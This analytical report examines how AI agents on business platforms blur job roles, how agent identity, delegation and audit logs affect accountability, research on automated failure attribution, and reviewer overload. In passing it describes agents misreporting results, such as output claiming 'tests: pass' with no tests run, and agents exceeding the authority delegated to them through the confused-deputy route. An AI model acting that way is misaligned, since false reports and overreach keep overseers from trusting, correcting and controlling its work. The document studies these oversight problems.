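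The firm 10K, which tracks the Salesforce job market, found that demand for developers fell by 12% in 2025, while demand for technical architects rose by 27%. *Why It's Harder to Start as a Salesforce Admin or Developer Today* (Morgan, 2025) reports that demand for administrators rose by 14%. These figures could mean that administrators with agents were taking over developers' simpler work, or that each developer was getting more done with AI and administrators' work had hardly changed.

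Practitioners disagree about what will happen next. Travis Dykstra, a senior business analyst, told Semjonova in *What Will These 6 Salesforce Roles Look Like as AI Develops?* that the administrator's and developer's jobs would merge and "your admin is going to be your primary developer". People in the trade already call this hybrid an "admineloper", and in McCarthy's figures 20% of administrators saw becoming one as a way to advance. Nick Hamm, the head of 10K, expects future administrators to be part technologist, part business analyst and part architect. The lead Salesforce engineer at LendInvest, a British lender, says the company already thinks of its administrators as "declarative developers" because they build automations without writing code.

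Battisson accepts that AI brings administrators and developers closer together, but still considers them distinct jobs. Morgan agrees and argues that the boundary now depends less on which tools people can use than on which responsibilities they own. Combridge, in SF Ben's *How the Salesforce Admin Role Is Evolving in 2026* (2026), sees administrators taking on more of the architect's job than the developer's, because they increasingly have to plan for the long term, which would mean that "admineloper" describes the wrong merger. All of these people make their living from Salesforce work, and their forecasts are informed opinion. Still, Battisson and Morgan seem right about job titles for now.

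Some employers have gone further and changed the jobs themselves. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered "full stack builders"*, LinkedIn replaced its training scheme for product managers with one that teaches coding, design and product management together. It also created a formal "Full Stack Builder" title, with its own career ladder, for people from any department. LinkedIn's job advert, *Associate Product Builder (APB)*, describes the entry-level role as "a blend between Product Manager, Designer and Engineer". Tomer Cohen, LinkedIn's longtime product chief, says in Miro's *The full-stack builder and the new shape of the product organization* that many of its best staff were already working across job boundaries before the company changed the jobs. Most companies that use Salesforce or SAP seem to have reached only the stage where tasks overlap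 but titles stay the same, and some may never go beyond it.

Salesforce has also created hybrid jobs. *New Salesforce Ecosystem Jobs of 2026* (Martin, 2026) describes the company's "forward deployed engineers", who build agents inside customers' companies, as a mixture of senior developer, technical architect and consultant. They work alongside "deployment strategists", whose job resembles a business analyst's, except that after making a recommendation they remain accountable for whether the agent launches and proves useful. This is a rare case of an employer stating the wider duty that comes with a wider job. But these jobs are at the company that sells the platform, so we can learn little from them about how its customers divide the work.

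### Duties move without an announcement

Somebody usually has to write a new job description when a title changes, which is an occasion to ask who answers for what. There may be no such occasion when only the tasks change. SF Ben warns Salesforce job seekers about "hidden requirements", which employers mention only at the interview or even after the employee has started. An administrator can therefore end up with a developer's duties without having accepted them.

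Some of this began long before agents. In McCarthy's figures, 43% of administrators work in teams with no dedicated developer, 53% feel that people expect too much of them, and 44% say employers often ask them to build things without clear requirements. Business analysis was the work they most wanted to hand to someone else. Melegati (2026), in *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals*, notes that specialist requirements engineers are found mainly in large companies, and that elsewhere the job generally falls to others, such as product managers. Many companies therefore never had the four separate people in the duplicate-accounts case. In those companies, the agent removes a different safeguard, which was that an administrator without a developer could not build certain things at all.

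Practitioners have proposed conflicting rules for who should own the result. Participants in the vibe-coding study mostly thought that the work belonged to whoever set its goals and guided the AI, even if the AI did most of it. Combridge says that people should not put code into production if they cannot read and explain it. Similarly, in an article on how the architect's role is evolving, Salesforce advises architects not to delegate a task to AI if they cannot assess the output.

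The first rule, based on intention, makes the builder in the duplicate-accounts case responsible for the whole merge, including the 310 accounts the agent should have left alone, because the merge was the builder's idea. Under Combridge's rule, the builder should never have run it. The intention rule is easy to apply and always identifies someone, but that person may have been unable to prevent the mistake. Combridge's rule is better because it requires some understanding before the damage is done. However, a company that enforced it would have to give up much of the speed it bought the agent for, and the administrators who work without a developer would often have to leave things unbuilt.

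Ownership can also become less clear as more people contribute. One participant told Li and colleagues that an AI-generated draft was no longer "my design" but something that everyone poked at, because anyone could now change it. Another thought teams should record who had signed off on what, because working out who was responsible would otherwise be a nightmare. Domingo sees a similar problem among Salesforce architects, where the work of making AI trustworthy currently falls to whoever on the team has time.

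None of these studies follows a failed change to find out who had to explain it. Their participants talk about ownership in general, often when discussing prototypes that could do little harm. They may talk about responsibility differently when something has gone wrong, such as when 310 customers' invoices are missing.

Salesforce's article on the administrator's role describes a move from "doing the work" to "owning the outcome". It says administrators must be able to explain why an AI behaved as it did, and that governance requires clear authority, including the power to pause or veto risky choices. Salesforce has a commercial interest in telling administrators that its agents elevate their job, but it is right to pair responsibility with authority. Employers don't always do this. In a survey of software professionals that Melegati cites, people described testers as shut out of decisions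 and then blamed for poor quality. An administrator who answers for agents but cannot stop them could easily end up in the same position.

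## Permissions and records: whose action the system says it was

An administrator who answers for an agent needs a way to stop it, which on a business platform mostly means controlling its permissions. Permissions also affect what anyone can find out later, because the platform logs each action under the account that performed it. Before agents, a company could usually assume that an employee had personally made any changes to records logged under their account.

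### How job boundaries became technical

Business platforms commonly use *role-based access control*. An administrator bundles permissions into a role, such as "developer", and assigns people to that role. The platform lets someone change a customer record only if at least one of their roles allows it. Someone who moves to another job should get a new role and lose the old one.

*Segregation of duties* is a rule that limits which permissions one person can combine, so that no one person may request, build, approve and run the same change. Long before software, bookkeepers held that whoever writes the cheques should not also sign them. A platform can enforce the rule by preventing one person from holding two conflicting roles, or by rejecting an approval from the person who submitted the change.

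In the old version of the account merge, a developer had permission to write a script and test it on a copy of the data, but only an administrator had permission to run it on live accounts. Colleagues had once kept to this division by custom alone. By then the platform enforced it too, and would have blocked a developer who tried to run the script without the administrator. The log recorded one person's name for writing and testing the script and another's for running it.

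This works only if people's permissions match their jobs. Unger and colleagues distinguish job roles from access roles, and the two may not match. The builder in the new version holds enough permissions to do everything, so an agent using them can too. The platform can check whether the account is allowed to merge customers, but not whether anybody thought about tax numbers.

A company could try to restore the separation by having one agent write the script and another approve it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes segregation of duties among the practices that companies can extend from people to agents. But it also cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The approving agent could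 easily share the first agent's mistake about branches of the same chain, in which case the company would have followed the rule without getting an independent check.

### Three accounts an agent can use

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent act under the builder's login. Software often does this with a *token*, data that a program presents to prove it has permission, under a standard called OAuth. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, points out that OAuth assumes a person is there to give consent, and that authority passes only once, from one application to one service. Agents often fit neither assumption. According to the review, developers who use OAuth unchanged either let the agent replay the user's token, which amounts to impersonating the user, or give it a permanent key with far too much access.

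That kind of key often belongs to a *service account*, an account for a program rather than a person, which several programs may share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against treating agents this way, because developers typically embed the credentials in configuration files and grant permanent permissions that nobody reviews. It cites surveys by the security firm CyberArk that found several dozen machine identities for every human one in a typical company, so reviewing them all would be a lot of work.

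The third arrangement gives each agent its own identity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an identity that is valid for only minutes at a time, along with a *delegation*. This is a token that names the person the agent is acting for, the task, the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry time. If the agent passes work on, it can hand over only part of its authority. The company can also record a *sponsor*, the person who answers for having the agent at all, who may not be the person using it.

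Suppose the finance director looks up one of the 310 wrong merges, in which the record for a grocery chain's Leeds branch was merged into the record for its York branch. The entries in this table are invented.

| The agent acts under | The log entry shows | It leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's login | User: the builder. Action: merge accounts | Did the builder do this, or did an agent? |
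| A shared service account | User: data-service. Action: merge accounts | Which program did this, and who asked for it? |
| Its own identity, with a sponsor | Agent: merge-agent. Acting for: the builder. Sponsor: head of sales operations. Action: merge accounts | Who decided that similar names were enough? |

If the agent uses the builder's login, the builder appears to have merged the two branches by hand. Thousands of merges in a few minutes would suggest software, but the director has to infer that. A builder who did merge two accounts by hand could also blame an agent.

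If the agent uses a shared service account, its actions may be logged under the same name as those of the stock system and the nightly invoice run. To trace the merge, the director would have to compare its time with records kept elsewhere, such as the builder's conversation with the agent. Even this might not be enough if two people were using agents that afternoon.

An entry under the agent's own identity is far more useful, especially a detailed one. For work that one agent passes to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. With similar details for the merge, the director could trace the missing invoice to the builder's instruction fairly quickly. However, the log would give the outcome as "completed", just as it would for the 3,690 accounts the agent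 was right to merge, because the script ran as written. It would also have no entry for the test that nobody ran.

Separate identities are the best of the three arrangements, and a company has little excuse for using the others when an agent can change live customer data.

### Sponsors, owners and nested tokens

Companies can already buy this from Microsoft, whose Entra Agent ID extends its system for managing employees' logins to agents and requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity. An agent may also have owners. In Microsoft's documentation, owners handle technical administration, while sponsors are accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions about its lifecycle. Microsoft offers a workflow that automatically transfers sponsorship when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs, so that no agent is left without one. An investigator therefore has to find out who the sponsor was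 on the day of the merge, and a sponsor who had only recently inherited the agent may know little about it.

Microsoft keeps sign-in logs for agents, and audit logs that cover operations an agent started or performed. But its activity logs for Graph, the interface through which programs reach data in Microsoft's services, do not currently separate agents from other identities. Microsoft says these logs list some agents as applications and others, which have their own user accounts, as users. A company can therefore give every agent its own identity and still have a log in which some agents look like employees. To tell which entries came from agents, the company has to combine the Graph logs with the sign-in logs.

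Products from different companies also need a common way to describe who is acting for whom. The main standard to build on is *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, which lets a program exchange one token for another and covers both impersonation and delegation. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) shows delegation in practice. The agent gets a token for the user and exchanges it for one that names the user and the agent in separate fields. Each time an agent calls another agent, the next token contains a further layer.

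A complete chain of names does not limit what anyone in it can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that authority should shrink at each handover, and that existing tokens do not enforce this by themselves. The builder's agent might pass the job to a second agent with full access to invoices, and the chain would still list both agents accurately.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a proposal called SUDP that comes closer to what the finance director needs. A custodian holds the credentials, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only the operation that matches that description. For the merge, the description could have included the matching rule, so the builder would at least have had a chance to see it.

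### Which agent, and on whose authority

Reid and colleagues separate two questions that people often confuse when they ask whose action something was. *Causal attribution* means finding which agent or step produced an outcome, and *principal attribution* means finding which person or body authorised the agent's action. A company can answer either without the other. For instance, if an agent acts under its builder's login, the finance director knows whose authority was used but not that an agent was involved.

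Both questions are harder to answer when several agents share a job. Suppose the builder's agent splits the merge among three others. One searches for similar accounts, another writes the matching rule, and the third runs the script. Each keeps its own record of what it received and produced.

Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which causal attribution then fails. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but so long and tangled that nobody can pick out the step that mattered. Or there may be no such step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. In the merge, the searching agent might reasonably list the Leeds and York branches as similar, and the next agent might reasonably treat the list as confirmed duplicates. Neither agent's record looks wrong by itself, so the mistake is visible only to someone who compares the two.

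Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list, another created an empty file for it, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed.

Principal attribution fails for more mundane reasons: agents share credentials, an agent serves several people without recording who asked for each task, or the company has never linked the agent's identity to a person. Splitting the job makes all of these more likely to matter, because the builder's name has to be passed on at every handover. If the searching agent leaves it out, the agent that runs the script has a record only of another agent's instruction. An agent may also ask a second agent to do something the first isn't allowed to do, which security specialists call the *confused deputy* problem. The log would show an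 agent acting within its permissions, although the person who started the task never had the authority to ask for that action.

Reid and colleagues regard failures of principal attribution as gaps in a company's controls, and say that mature standards already contain the technology to close them. But *AI Identity* reports that industry guidelines and a project of NIST, the US standards agency, both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a serious obstacle. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) likewise finds that existing specifications do not represent delegation relationships consistently.

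Reid and colleagues and McGuinness are partly talking about different situations. Reid and colleagues make their claim about a company that controls all the agents involved and can require each one to pass on the builder's name. McGuinness is concerned with agents that act across company boundaries, where nobody can require this. The wholesale company is in the easier position unless its agents call a supplier's agents.

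When Reid and colleagues talked to companies in 2026, they also found that few were deliberately connecting agents across departments. They mention coding tools as an exception, since these already split a task among several worker agents. A builder is likely to use this kind of tool, so a company may end up with split records even if nobody there decided to set up several agents.

### Can software find the faulty step?

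If the records are too long for people to read, another AI may be able to read them and identify which agent caused a failure, a task researchers call *automated failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first dataset for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents.

Three experts labelled each failure with the agent at fault and the *decisive error*. The decisive error is the earliest step where a correct action by the agent, with later steps following from it, would have made the task succeed. The experts each spent between 23 and 31 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their cases. The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

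Two steps in the merge would pass this test. The 310 accounts would have stayed separate if the matching rule had been better, or if the agent had tried the script on a copy and acted on the result. The definition selects the matching rule because it came earlier. The builder's vague instruction came earlier still, but the definition excludes it because it was not a step by an agent.

Later work has improved the scores in several ways. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the methods fuller records. Who&When contains only what agents produced, which Chen, Wang and colleagues judged too little to find the fault reliably in at least 21% of its cases. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, also includes what each agent received. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traced how errors spread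 from step to step before deciding where the fault lay. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The table gives each study's best scores, which sometimes come from different models.

| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
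| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, reading full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, also re-running the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, shorter logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, longer logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, shorter logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, longer logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

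Progress has been fast, but these methods still miss the right step about half the time or more. Some of the figures are also less reliable than they look. Zheng and colleagues' scores on the longer logs rise in steps of 3.57 points, which implies that they tested only 28 logs. Chen and colleagues' scores in the table come from tests in which the AI already had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the AI found the right step in 26.1% of cases when it read the full records. A company investigating a merge often has no list of correct answers, since it would have used such a list to do the merge.

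The low scores may improve. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models as they processed the logs. For one model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The model's internal activity apparently contained information about the right step that its answers often didn't reflect.

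The most recent paper, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained a small program to rank log entries by how likely each was to be the decisive error. The program found the exact step in 90.86% of cases where researchers had planted the error, but only 27.06% and 37.46% of cases in two sets of natural failures. With types of agent system it had not seen in training, it did no better overall than always picking the last step. It is more useful for making a shortlist. On one of the natural sets, its top three candidates included the fault 77.78% of the time, which could save an investigator many hours.

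Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), of Salesforce, raise a more basic objection to all methods that only read logs. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, they argue that investigators cannot tell from a finished record whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They say investigators should restore the system to an earlier point, change only the suspected factor in what the agent sees, and let it run again. For the merge, that would mean going back to just before the agent wrote the rule, adding a note that branches pay their own bills, and seeing whether the 310 accounts survive.

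Restoring a system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored them from copies that appeared identical. At the higher of two simulated rates of tool failure, 20 of the 24 behaved differently from the original run. The copies omitted the position of a random-number generator, and restoring it fixed the problem. Their point about exact restoration seems right, and it applies to companies that keep detailed logs but cannot re-run what happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such a log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation" and advises keeping a person responsible for important findings about causes.

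### Fault depends on who had the duty

Researchers also differ over what counts as the faulty step, so better software would not remove every disagreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collected several experts' labels for each of 289 logs and kept the disagreements, because experts may reasonably differ about how the agents should have done the task.

A finding that looks purely causal often contains a decision about duty. When one agent makes an error that another was supposed to catch, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second agent. If the merge had included a checking agent, Zhang and colleagues' definition would still point to the matching rule, while Chen and colleagues' would point to the check. The log could not show which is right, because they disagree about whose job it was to prevent the mistake. Liao and colleagues similarly use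 rules about "responsibility boundaries", such as the one between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) makes that decision explicit. Du and Chen designed the system for fleets of robots, but it would suit business software too. Each agent or person signs every message and cites the earlier messages it acts on, so nobody can alter the record unnoticed. The system then reports separately which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted.

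It also calculates a degree of responsibility for each participant. The formula is 1 / (|X| + |W|), where X is the smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the harm, and W is the set of other actions that the calculation must hold fixed. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, each gets one half. In the merge, either changing the matching rule or adding the missing test would have prevented the harm, so each could get a score of 1. The scores do not have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame.

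However, the missing test counts only if somebody had a registered duty to run it, and nobody at the wholesale company did. That would leave the matching rule as a cause, and it may not have breached a duty either. If it didn't, Du and Chen's system would find a harm and a cause, but nobody culpable. They offer its findings to inform human and legal judgment, not to replace it.

Records of human decisions have a similar limit. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that people followed a process from evidence for judging whether the process was good enough. A log may show that a person had the chance to override a system's decision, but not whether that person reviewed the decision properly.

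Even with flawless records, the finance director would have several names. The builder authorised the merge, the sponsor authorised the agent's presence on the platform, and an administrator authorised its access to live accounts, but none of them authorised merging Leeds into York. A log can show all of this, but not who should answer for the lost invoices, because that depends on duties the company may never have assigned. If it hasn't assigned them, the director will probably start with the builder, whose name is on the log entry.

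## Approval without understanding

A company can require a person to approve its agents' work before it takes effect. If the wholesale company had done this, the log of the account merge would have contained a human approval as well as the agent's actions, and the finance director could have asked the approver to defend the merge. But the approver could have defended it only if they had understood it.

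*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that once agents produce enough work, the people approving it often won't understand what they approve. The paper discusses code that agents write, automated tests check, and a person approves. Its argument also applies to other agent work that people approve one item at a time.

### Authority and capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar separate two things that people usually expect an approver to have. The first, *authority*, is the formal right to trigger a decision that is irreversible or binds others, in an organisation that recognises the person as the decision-maker. It doesn't require understanding. A manager whose approval the platform requires has authority even if they approve everything without opening it.

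*Capacity* is the ability to understand a change well enough, in the time available, to justify taking responsibility for it. This means working out what the change takes in, what it does and how it could plausibly fail. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the original material, such as the code and records of how it ran.

A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision took effect but nobody had both authority and capacity. If D is a decision and E is any person or body, the formal definition is:

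Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A vacuum exists when D happened and no one had both authority over D and capacity for D. One person with both is enough to prevent it, but the two can't be split between people. In the account merge, the builder had the authority. Finance staff knew that branches of a chain pay their own bills, but they had no say in the merge and never saw the matching rule.

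A reviewer can approve work without understanding it even when nobody breaks a rule, the tests pass and the software works as designed. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "ritual review" for an approval that no longer depends on understanding, and point out that it looks the same in the records as a careful one.

### Sixty changes a day

In the rest of the model, G is the rate at which changes need approval, and H is the rate at which reviewers can meaningfully check them. As long as G is no higher than H, reviewers can understand each change. Agents can raise G almost without limit because many of them can work at once, but H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

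Suppose a reviewer has 240 minutes a day and needs 20 minutes to understand a change. The reviewer can understand H = 240 / 20 = 12 changes a day. If agents produce G = 60 changes a day, five times as many, reviewing them all leaves 240 / 60 = 4 minutes for each. That is long enough to read the description, glance at the code and see that the tests passed.

Now suppose the reviewer is a builder who trained as an analyst and has to approve work that a developer or architect would once have checked. The builder needs 40 minutes per change because they have to look up things a specialist would know, so H falls to 6.

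| Changes a day (G) | Minutes for each | Share of the time the specialist needs | Share of the time the builder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 200% | 100% |
| 12 | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 | 4 | 20% | 10% |

At 12 changes a day, the specialist has enough time to check each one properly and the builder has half the time they need, but the log would show 12 approvals for either of them. Checking all 60 changes properly would take five specialists or ten such builders.

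Romanchuk and Bondar say understanding disappears when G exceeds τH, not as soon as it exceeds H. The factor τ (tau) depends on the reviewer's expertise, the tools and the complexity of the work. If people can still make sense of a change in half the usual time, τ is 2, and the specialist crosses the threshold above 24 changes a day and the builder above 12. They argue that past the threshold, checking stops affecting decisions altogether rather than getting gradually worse.

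This seems too strong. A specialist who could quickly tell which of 60 changes were risky could spend 20 minutes on each of the 12 riskiest and approve the other 48 without close review. The vacuum would then cover 48 decisions instead of 60.

In another way, the model may be too optimistic. Romanchuk and Bondar stress time, access and attention more than expertise, and the 40-minute figure assumes that the builder will eventually understand the change. Someone who has never worked with invoicing may not know that it depends on account numbers, and might not learn this from another hour with the script. The builder's H for such a change is close to zero, so one person doing all four jobs can create a vacuum with a single change a day.

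The numbers also depend on what counts as a decision. Checking 4,000 merged accounts at one minute each would take nearly 67 hours. Checking the rule that matched them might take 40 minutes and would probably reveal more. A company can sometimes close part of the gap just by asking people to approve something more useful, such as the rule instead of each merge.

### Do more automated tests make it worse?

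After a bad change gets through, companies often add more automated tests to their *continuous integration*, the practice of automatically building and testing software with every change. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that once reviewers are overloaded, extra tests widen the gap between approval and understanding, for two reasons. A green tick for a passed test is much quicker to read than code, so a busy reviewer with more ticks to look at spends less time on the code. Over time, the team also starts treating ticks as the normal basis for approval and stops routinely examining the code, so H falls even if everyone has as much time as before.

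A tick may also mean less than it appears to. The paper describes an invented program that coordinates agents and treats a task as finished if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks are open and the agent has confirmed at least twice that the task is finished. Another component looks for the words "tests: pass" in the agent's report but doesn't run any tests.

Manji (2026) reports in *Who Approved This?* that a script at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, recorded four changes as having passed their tests because it read a summary instead of the required test's result. Three had failed, and the fourth had been merged before its test started. Even a real pass may be weak evidence that a change works. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 edits that agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak checks of the results or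 no explicit ones.

Research on how tests affect reviewers is mostly older, and its findings are mixed. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) cites a finding that people discussed changes less after projects adopted continuous integration. *Quality Gatekeepers* (2021) found that communication also fell, and more changes were accepted, after 1,194 open-source projects adopted review bots. But discussion could have fallen simply because the software had already caught the trivial errors. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found that successful builds were more likely to attract new reviewers. Some practitioners in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said that automation let them concentrate on logic, security and design.

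Reviewers also say that passing tests isn't enough when AI wrote the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners whether they would accept code changes without further explanation if the tests passed. For a change meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% were likely to accept it if a human wrote it and 19.7% if an AI did. The researchers warn that the wording and order of their questions may have exaggerated the gap.

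Tests can raise or lower H. If they save five minutes per change, the specialist's H rises from 12 to 16, but if they lead the specialist to stop reading code, H falls. Romanchuk and Bondar plausibly explain the second effect but don't show that it usually outweighs the first. Their claim that tests alone won't be enough for a reviewer who faces five times too many changes is better supported. Tests can still prevent damage, regardless of their effect on accountability.

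### How people review agents' changes

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is schematic and includes no measurements. They say it requires only that a threshold exists, not that anyone knows its value. That is fair logically, but it leaves open whether real teams have crossed the threshold. Other researchers have studied how people review agents' code, mostly on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes that others can comment on, approve or reject. This evidence covers programmers, not people who run Salesforce or SAP, and much of it dates from 2025, when agents were weaker.

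Many agent changes get no human review, but the same is true of human changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent changes. Most of the others were reviewed only by AI, and people reviewed about 16% of the total. Within the same projects, however, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. The comments differed more, with about 26% of human comments on agents' changes giving instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human changes.

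Human review of agents' changes also seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of accepted agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human figure of about 14% by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agent changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. This matters a lot for a builder, who may be the only person to look at the agent's work.

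The data closest to work across job boundaries comes from *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026), which examines changes to both an application and the setup that tests, builds and runs it. In two collections of changes from June and July 2025, 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' changes of this kind were merged without outside review, typically in under 31 minutes. Those that people reviewed typically took about 16 to 50 hours. Agents' changes that crossed this boundary were less likely to get outside review in one collection but more likely in the other, so it is hard to say whether crossing the boundary itself weakens review.

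Company records show clearer signs of overload. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use. When AI use was high, the median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5%, the number of changes accepted without any review by 31.3%, and incidents per change by 242.7%. These increases are roughly what the model predicts when G outgrows H. But Faros sells software for monitoring engineering teams, the comparison can't show that AI caused the increases, and agents opened fewer than 1% of the changes on their own. Changes also became about 50% larger, which could explain some of the extra review time and incidents.

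Reviewers still reject AI's work. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that teams accept AI-assisted changes at less than half the rate of human ones. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human changes did.

### Too little time, or too much trust?

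*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers might ignore problems, assuming "the bot would have written it" if anything else were wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar say they are describing a different problem. A reviewer with automation bias has time to check and doesn't, whereas a reviewer with 60 changes a day has to rely on the machine however sceptical they are. A company would need to know which problem it has, because giving people more time may not help if they trust the agent too much.

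The best evidence that reviewers relax with practice comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of human changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval still rose with experience after accounting for the date and the size of the change.

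Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. Reviews also arrived later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, which they interpret as more time in the queue and less time spent reading. That is plausible, but they measured neither reading time nor the quality of the code. If the agents improved that year, as they probably did, reviewers could reasonably have approved more and commented less. Even in the later period, most reviews did not end in approval.

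Experiments give less support to automation bias. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants examined those passages just as thoroughly as the rest and looked at them for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. However, they had up to ten minutes for each file of about 77 lines, and no other work waiting. The experiment shows that people can be careful with code labelled as AI-generated when they have time, but it doesn't test what they do when 60 changes are waiting. The researchers also didn't count how many defects participants found.

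*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Singh and colleagues measured wrong decisions by 385 developers. Telling developers that AI had written a revision had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted it, but more complex code made them accept more incorrect revisions. This fits the builder's case, where the danger is that the work is too hard to judge, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

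Reviewers' accounts of their own behavior are harder to interpret. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI's changes than human ones. The share who would block a change if they still had doubts rose from 19.4% for human changes to 43.9% for AI's. But in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, 96% did not trust AI's code to work correctly and only 48% always checked it before committing it, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Distrust doesn't reliably lead to checking, so trust alone probably doesn't explain why developers skip it. Lack of time is probably part of the reason.

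Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not raise H. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The reviews helped them find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. One engineer at Bashi AI uses agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings against real data. Manji notes that someone who works this way may miss the same problems the agents miss.

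Overload and difficulty seem to explain more of these approvals than blind faith in machines does, although regular reviewers may also become less careful. The evidence on missed defects is thin because most of these studies record whether someone approved a change, and very few establish whether the approval was a mistake.

### Someone set the pace

Agents can produce 60 changes a day for one reviewer only if the company lets them. Somebody bought the agents, allowed that many changes and decided that one reviewer was enough. That person had authority over the arrangement and could have understood it, since 240 minutes for 60 changes leaves four minutes each. On this view, Romanchuk and Bondar find a responsibility vacuum only because they look at each approval and ignore the decisions that made it meaningless.

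This is a strong objection, and some of the evidence supports it. Faros found that use of AI tools rose because companies had spent the past year pushing staff to use them, while the share of developers with licences stayed flat. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 articles and online discussions, and conclude that a team's expertise and the way it organises review decide whether agents help or harm. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves offer three options: limiting changes to what people can check, making someone answer for whole batches or systems, or letting the software act on its own authority and treating the results as the organisation's liability. Senior managers can choose any of these, but a reviewer usually can't.

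The manager who set the pace should answer for the predictable results. If a reviewer has time to check only 12 of 60 changes, some bad ones will get through, and not knowing which ones in advance doesn't excuse the manager. The reviewer may share the responsibility if they could have refused to approve changes they didn't understand. If they would have lost their job for it, they couldn't realistically fulfil their duty to refuse, and more of the responsibility belongs to the manager.

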